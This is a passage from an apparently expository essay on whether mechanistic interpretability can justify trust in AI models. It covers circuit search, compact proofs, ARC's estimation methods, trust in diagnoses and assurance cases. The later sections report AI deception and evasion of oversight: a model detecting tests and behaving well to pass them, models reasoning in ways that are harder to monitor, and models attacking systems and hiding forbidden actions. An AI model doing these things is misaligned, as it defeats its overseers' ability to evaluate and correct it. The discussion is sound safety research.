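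It is easy to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a more modest goal. Such a circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron that it needs, but the rest may be superfluous. Suppose a researcher removes neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the output and the empty one doesn't, so at some step removing a single neuron must destroy the output. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about 20 tests for a million neurons, and the circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues think existing automated searches often find circuits of this kind, which would explain why the circuits contain unnecessary parts and vary so much.

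These results are about the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to analyze, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The results are also about exact answers, so a researcher who accepts a circuit that is right on 99% of inputs may have an easier problem.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to judge explanations. On their view, a researcher who understands a model should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input, and a good explanation leads to a short proof of a tight lower bound on accuracy. The proof must be short because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding. The bound must also be tight, because it takes almost no proof to show that accuracy is at least 0%.

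They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

The explanation shortens the proof in stages. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 17 million. Because the head takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Shorter proofs can also treat many cases together, because attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

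| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check at most three distinct numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group cases by the size of the numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. Shortening the proof further loosens the bound much more. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind, models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to have tighter bounds, which supports using the bound as a measure of faithfulness.

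Causal scrubbing replaces the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with random samples, while a compact proof assumes that this activity takes the worst possible values. This gives a guarantee, but small errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that the model multiplies together, the actual error in the product was small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

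A weak bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" seems essentially right about these models, even though the shorter proofs guarantee only 70% accuracy, partly because a proof demands certainty. *Evaluating Explanations* nevertheless recommends compact proofs as a test of any causal-mechanistic explanation, because proof length measures simplicity and the bound measures accuracy. It also cites further work from 2024 and 2025 that uses the method. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior.

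### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that funded Gross and colleagues' project, has tried to develop such estimates. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default rule for two quantities X and Y when nothing is known about how they are related:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

Christiano and colleagues use "heuristic argument" to mean a case for an estimate that relies on treating quantities as independent until someone notices a connection between them.

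For example, suppose a network gives a dangerous answer only when two internal checks both fail, and each fails on 10% of inputs. With no other information, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A researcher then notices that both checks depend on an earlier component, which is inactive on 8% of inputs, and that both fail whenever it is inactive. On the other 92% of inputs, each check must fail about 2.2% of the time to bring its total to 10%. If the checks are otherwise independent, the new estimate is

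0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.080, or 8%

The researcher might later discover that a third component blocks the dangerous answer whenever the shared component is inactive, which would lower the estimate to about 0.04%. If that is the true figure, the first estimate of 1% was closer than the second, even though the second used more information and made no mistake. Christiano and colleagues expect that even the best possible method will sometimes give a less accurate estimate when it has more information.

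An overlooked connection can also make a confident estimate completely wrong. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 2, which most mathematicians believe. But the same argument suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, and there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The argument gives this false conclusion a probability of 1, because such probabilities allow for chance but not for unnoticed connections.

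Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best estimate. It should accept proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and give the same answer whatever the order of the arguments. In 2022 they knew of no program that met all their conditions. A chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continues this work from a different perspective. Its aim is a single theoretical framework for estimates based on a very large class of arguments.

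### Estimates without running the model

In 2025, according to *ARC progress update*, the Alignment Research Center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling does. Sampling often misses rare failures. If a model fails on one input in ten million, a million random tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. The centre instead imagines attaching a detector of catastrophic outputs to the network and estimating the detector's average reading from the network's weights and a mechanistic explanation.

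The centre has since done this for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of such an MLP without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling in theory and in experiments.

This is an advance on the informal arguments of 2022, but random networks are the easy case, because training hasn't given them any structure to explain. The centre compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, tracking the structure that training adds, to be much harder. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists tools for identifying that structure among the ingredients still needed. The results so far don't include an explanation of a trained language model.

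### Detecting an unusual reason

*Research update*, another post from the centre, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as a possible use of heuristic estimates. The aim is to detect when a model gives an ordinary output for an unusual reason.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained a film-review classifier that learned to associate certain actors with positive reviews. Suppose researchers explain its answers on a set of reviews that don't mention those actors. They find that a review's wording determines most of the margin between "positive" and "negative", and that everything else contributes about zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a new review, the wording contributes −1, but the heads that respond to an actor's name contribute 3, so the classifier answers "positive" by a margin of 2.

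The answer itself isn't suspicious, but a review with this wording would receive a positive answer only about 2% of the time if the other contributions were normally distributed, as the explanation assumes. The usual reason therefore doesn't account for the output, and the system can flag it. This is more selective than flagging all unusual activity. A review of a film about beekeeping might activate many rare features, but the system wouldn't flag it if its wording still accounted for the answer.

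Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how well a simple version might work. The IOI circuit describes how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, so a disagreement between the circuit and the model suggests that something else affected the output. The circuit disagreed with the model on about 85% of the model's errors and 0.5% of its right answers. Flagging every disagreement in 100,000 sentences with 884 errors would therefore catch about 750 errors and also flag about 500 right answers. An explanation that accounts for few of the model's errors can thus be useful for detecting them. These results may be unusually favourable, because the task is narrow and most of these errors came from inputs that the circuit left out.

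A flag means only that the reason was unusual, and an unusual reason can be a good one. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's heads receive different signals when the order of the names changes, so a detector based on one order might flag correct answers for the other. The detector could also have missed the shortcut if the original reviews had included the planted actors, because the shortcut could then have become part of the usual explanation.

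## Whether a defeasible explanation justifies trust

When a system flags an output because the model reached it for an unusual reason, someone still has to decide whether to rely on the output. Queloz and Beckmann consider a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She doesn't already know the right diagnosis, so she can't check the model's answer against it. They argue that she needs to know something about how the model produced the diagnosis.

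### From track records to sound circuitry

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The doctor has to decide whether to trust the model about this particular patient, whose case is unusual.
2. A high benchmark score doesn't settle the matter, because a model can score well by relying on shortcuts.
3. Success with relevantly similar patients doesn't settle it either. Which patients are similar depends on the disease, and the disease is what she is trying to identify.
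4. Past success supports trust in a new case only if something persists in the model from one case to the next.
5. So she needs evidence about what produces the model's answers, and in particular whether it tracks causes and symptoms or only words that tend to occur together.

To see why the second step matters, suppose two models both score 95%. The first is correct for 95% of patients of every kind. The second is always correct when the notes contain a certain textbook phrase, which 90% of the benchmark cases do, and correct half the time when they don't. If this patient's notes lack the phrase, the first model deserves far more trust. Behavioural evidence could distinguish the two models, but only after someone suspected that the phrase mattered and scored notes with and without it separately. Examining a model's internals is one way to find out what to test for.

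The third step is convincing for undiagnosed diseases but less so for routine work, where a hospital can usually identify which earlier chest scans resemble a new one without knowing what the new one shows.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. If a model keeps succeeding, something in it must persist, but the doctor might have good evidence of this without knowing what it is. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were reasonable to trust it. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that aspirin kept doing the same job in much the same kind of body, while the doctor has no such assurance about her patient. This reply seems right, but it limits the argument to cases unlike those in the model's record.

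She should hope to find sound circuitry, which would give reliable answers if it governed the output. On their full definition, the answers would be reliable because the circuitry's internal states correspond, at least roughly and not by accident, to the things in the domain that matter to the task and to how those things depend on one another. The interpretation of the states needs independent support, which rules out an alignment map so flexible that it could match any algorithm to the network.

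The model must then contain sound circuitry, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. Failures of different conditions can look the same from outside. Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably that circuitry takes effect. A model with crude circuitry that always takes effect and one with excellent circuitry that often doesn't will both give patchy results. The first needs deeper pre-training, while post-training may be enough to repair the second.

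A claim that a model meets the conditions should also state which cases and conditions of use it covers, including how many intermediate steps the model may write before it answers. A claim about one ability does not extend to another. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. But given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Similarly, when Claude explains how it added 36 and 59, it describes carrying a ten, as schools teach, and not the two pathways it actually used. A fluent explanation of a diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the model used the knowledge in the explanation to reach the diagnosis.

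Queloz and Beckmann conclude that if the evidence supports all this, it gives "defeasible, pro tanto warrant" for trusting the outputs within the scope. "Pro tanto" means that the evidence counts in favour of trust to some extent, but other considerations may outweigh it. This conclusion is suitably modest, but the doctor also has to know how much the evidence counts, and Queloz and Beckmann offer no way to measure that.

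### One diagnosis and a general calculator

Which of a model's outputs an explanation justifies trusting depends on what the researchers found. The attribution graph for the pregnant patient showed Claude 3.5 Haiku using connections between her symptoms, preeclampsia and its other signs. Queloz and Beckmann think this supports trust in that type of diagnosis for that type of patient. It does not support trust in the model's diagnoses of appendicitis, because the connections concern only preeclampsia.

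Their example of wider trust comes from Llama 3.1 8B. In 2026 Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP for ordinary sums and for arithmetic with months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it turns the question into 8 + 6. The neurons represent numbers as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, the answer 14 occupies the same position as 4, 9 and 19, and the circle with period 20 separates them. Later layers convert 14 into February.

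Someone who knows this has a reason to expect correct answers to untested questions, including kinds of addition that were not in the study. The mechanism also suggests a limit to that trust, because all six periods divide 100 and so the circles alone cannot distinguish 14 from 114. This hardly matters for months, but it weakens the case for trusting the model with larger sums, unless another part of the model supplies the hundreds.

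A general circuit such as the calculator can justify broad trust in one step of a process without justifying equally broad trust in the final answer. Suppose the calculator never makes a mistake, but the model converts the question into the right numbers on 95% of prompts and converts the sum back into the right month on 95%. If the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel, the model will be right about 90% of the time.

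### Reliability without explanation

Some philosophers deny that trust requires any account of the mechanism. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability matters mostly as a means to other ends, such as justified belief in a model's outputs or the detection of discrimination, and that people can often reach those ends without it. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue similarly about medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Their view, called computational reliabilism, is that a doctor is justified in believing a result that comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence for reliability includes verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a doctor who is justified in believing a result may still need further reasons before acting on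 it.

Testing can limit how high a model's error rate is likely to be, even if we know nothing about its mechanism. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases from the same source is below about 0.1%. This limit doesn't apply to cases from a different source.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reply that developers often cannot test a model exhaustively because it has too many possible inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures of an object and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain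 and to predict for other objects. A similar weakness would be dangerous in a system that checks for weapons at an airport.

This example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. They want holistic explanations, which capture a model's entire functional organisation, and nobody has such an explanation of a large language model. With CLIP, knowing about one kind of neuron was enough. Testing the model by sticking a label on an apple also takes much less work than studying neurons, once someone has thought of it.

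Behavioural tests sometimes show that a network has generalised before anyone can explain how. Queloz and Beckmann recount how researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. At first the network seemed only to memorise its examples. But after a researcher left it training over a vacation, it was accurate on sums it had never seen. Other researchers later worked out the general procedure it had learned.

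Durán and Jongsma could accept evidence about the mechanism as another indicator of reliability, so the dispute is mostly about whether such evidence is ever necessary. It probably isn't for routine scans, because hospitals have many similar cases and can check which answers were right. But there may be no comparable cases for the doctor's patient, and evidence about the mechanism could then be the only evidence that bears directly on the answer.

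### Explanations that leave out the rare cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic explanations can help where they are most needed. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, a vastly smaller model could presumably do the same work. A usable explanation therefore has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the cases that fit no simple rule, which are often where risks arise.

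They also cite earlier results from the field. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In an earlier study, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT followed a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset.

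The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit missed most of GPT-2 small's errors. But Zhang and colleagues explained many of those errors by adding to the circuit, so an explanation that omits rare cases can still be a good starting point for explaining them.

The argument from size also applies mainly to explanations of everything a model does. The doctor wants to know why the model gave one answer, and that explanation might be short even though the model is complicated. The objection is harder to answer when an explanation has to cover future patients, because nobody knows which ones will be exceptions. Cammarata now says that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, the neurons they don't understand could be the ones that matter in unusual cases.

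### Showing that deception is absent

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), which gives his personal views, he predicts that current approaches will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He argues that interpretability methods make errors, that there is usually no known truth to check them against, and that it is difficult to prove a model is not deceptive. He does not expect behavioural methods to do better, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. However, he also told 80,000 Hours that if developers get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them.

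Absence is logically harder to prove than presence. A researcher can explain an answer by finding a mechanism that produced it, but showing that a model will never deceive its users requires ruling out every mechanism that might make it do so, on every input it might receive. Finding one harmful circuit and showing that it is inactive would not be enough, because another mechanism could produce the same behaviour. Treating it as enough would repeat the localisation fallacy, with a harmful circuit in place of a sound one.

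However, the difference between past and future outputs matters more than the difference between good and harmful mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann's fourth condition, that sound circuitry controls the output, implies that nothing outweighs that circuitry. Researchers can check this for an answer the model has already given by measuring what the other components contributed and intervening on them. For future answers, the claim covers every possible rival mechanism and every input within the scope. A doctor who trusts the model's next diagnosis therefore also relies on a claim of absence, although a much narrower one than "this model never deceives anyone".

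A proven limit on how much the other components can subtract would be enough for such a claim, even without a complete inventory, as in the toy circuit. So far, researchers have such proofs only for small or specially simplified networks.

A failed search is also evidence of absence if we know how often such searches succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a search detects 90% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. If the search could detect only 30% of hidden goals, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 7.2%.

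Researchers can estimate how often an investigation would find a hidden goal by training one into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one such exercise. The estimate may not apply to goals that develop on their own, especially in a model that can tell when someone is investigating it. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

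### Assurance cases

Engineers faced the problem of unknown exceptions long before language models existed. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they write assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular environment.

*Eliminative Argumentation* (John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, 2015) builds such a case by listing reasons for doubt and trying to eliminate them. Its example is the claim that a light will come on when someone turns the switch. The claim would be false if the bulb were defective, there were no power, or the switch weren't connected. Someone shakes the bulb to eliminate the first doubt and hears no rattle. That evidence has defeaters too, because the person may be hard of hearing, or the bulb may be of a kind that doesn't rattle when it breaks.

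They express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, which is not a probability. If two of the three doubts about the light are gone but nobody has checked the power, the chance that it will come on is not two-thirds. An author who thinks of only one doubt and eliminates it gets a perfect score. The count is a useful record of the work done, but it depends heavily on how hard people looked for doubts, and it gives serious and trivial doubts equal weight.

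*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets a stricter standard, requiring a justification to be indefeasible. This means the people responsible must be sure enough that they have considered everything relevant and that no credible new information would change their decision. Whoever writes the justification should also record the defeaters they investigated, how they resolved each one, and which doubts they knowingly accepted.

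This standard applies to a decision, and a decision can stand even if an explanation that supported it fails. Mechanistic explanations can therefore meet the standard even though further information can overturn most of them. Suppose a hospital will accept a tool that makes fewer than one error in 100 cases, and the evidence suggests a rate of one in 1,000. If researchers then discover an overlooked mechanism that raises the estimate to three in 1,000, their explanation was incomplete, but the tool still qualifies.

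The word "credible" is harder to apply. Engineers don't have to rule out every conceivable surprise, but they do have to know which ones to take seriously. Before researchers examined GPT-2 small's errors, few would have thought it credible that the object John gives to Mary could make the model choose the wrong name. People have long experience of how light switches fail but much less of how language models do, so a claim that no credible defeater remains deserves more suspicion when it is about a language model.

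### The defeaters of one circuit claim

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read doctors' notes and work out the month of each patient's follow-up appointment. The hospital's assurance case relies on the claim that the model gives the right month because it uses an addition circuit like the one in Llama 3.1, and that it will do so for intervals of up to 24 months.

| What might defeat the claim | What evidence would answer it |
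|---|---|
| The same analysis finds an equally good "circuit" in an untrained model | Copies of the model with random weights score much lower |
| The finding depends on one team's choices | A second team reaches the same result independently |
| The circuit is active, but memorised pairs of months produce the answer | Inserting the circuit's activity from another sum changes the month to match |
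| The model misreads an interval, such as "the quarter after next" | The circuit receives the right numbers across many wordings |
| Something else in the note, such as a mention of Christmas, outweighs the circuit | The model still follows the circuit on notes written to distract it |
| The hospital updates the model or gives it fewer steps in which to answer | Staff repeat the tests after each change |

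The first two defeaters concern the analysis itself. They undercut the inference to a circuit but don't suggest that the model will give a wrong month. The second is easy to underestimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how neuroscience research groups got different results when they asked the same question of the same dataset. The next three defeaters concern what the model does with a note, and the last concerns whether the evidence still applies.

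Researchers could answer the first three fairly conclusively, but not the fourth and fifth. Doctors can write an unlimited variety of notes, so tests can only make a failure less likely. If the hospital instead asks every question in one fixed form, with 12 possible starting months and 24 intervals, staff can check all 288 answers and no longer need the circuit. The explanation is therefore most useful for free-form notes, where it also leaves the most doubt.

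By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the circuit alone is therefore not enough for free-form notes, because the discovery of a new kind of distracting note would be credible information that could change the hospital's decision. The hospital could avoid this problem by having the model extract only the date and the interval, showing both to a member of staff, and leaving the sum to ordinary calendar software. New findings about the addition circuit would then not affect the decision. The doctor with the unusual patient has no software that can check the diagnosis, so she has to rely more on the explanation, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

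### What developers do with internal evidence

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications don't use AI because nobody can fully limit its behaviour. He hoped that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) systematically, instead of discovering each one by trial and error. Blocking them systematically would require something close to the completeness that Nanda considers unlikely.

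Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The team was disappointed by progress in the field, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors, self-repair made interventions hard to interpret, and models had begun to act over many steps with external tools. The team had also predicted that classifiers based on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this prediction was mostly wrong.

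The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for a safety goal, and it tries the simplest methods first. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Under this approach, an explanation is good enough when it helps with the task. This standard suits explanations with a narrow purpose, but the team acknowledges that a method can succeed at the proxy and fail at the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would miss strategic deception.

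*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such measures will crowd out understanding, because only research that beats simpler methods on a metric will survive. This is a danger if the tasks reward only control. But the team also recommends tasks that test understanding, such as finding a minimal change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. Someone with a correct explanation should do well at that, although they could also find the change by trial and error.

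Internal evidence helped Anthropic interpret its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When a team led by Jack Lindsey altered the model's activations by subtracting a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

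The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It could be too low, because the intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, because the intervention itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Researchers could check for the latter by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size. Still, the experiment showed that the model's perfect score deserved less weight as evidence of good behaviour. This is a more limited use of internal evidence than the one Queloz and Beckmann imagine, in which the system cards published with new models might one day certify that sound circuitry governs certain tasks.

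Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand models fully, but it has since shifted toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings make written reasoning weaker evidence of safety and internal monitoring more urgent, but they don't show that internal monitoring works.

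Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's researchers now help investigate what a model was "thinking" in such incidents and what led to its decisions. Explaining a past incident requires less than monitoring future behaviour, because researchers have the recorded prompts and outputs and can often rerun the model with one thing changed. A monitor has to recognise misbehaviour in situations nobody has yet examined. Good evidence about why a model covered up one action justifies watching for the same mechanism, but the next cover-up may involve a different one.
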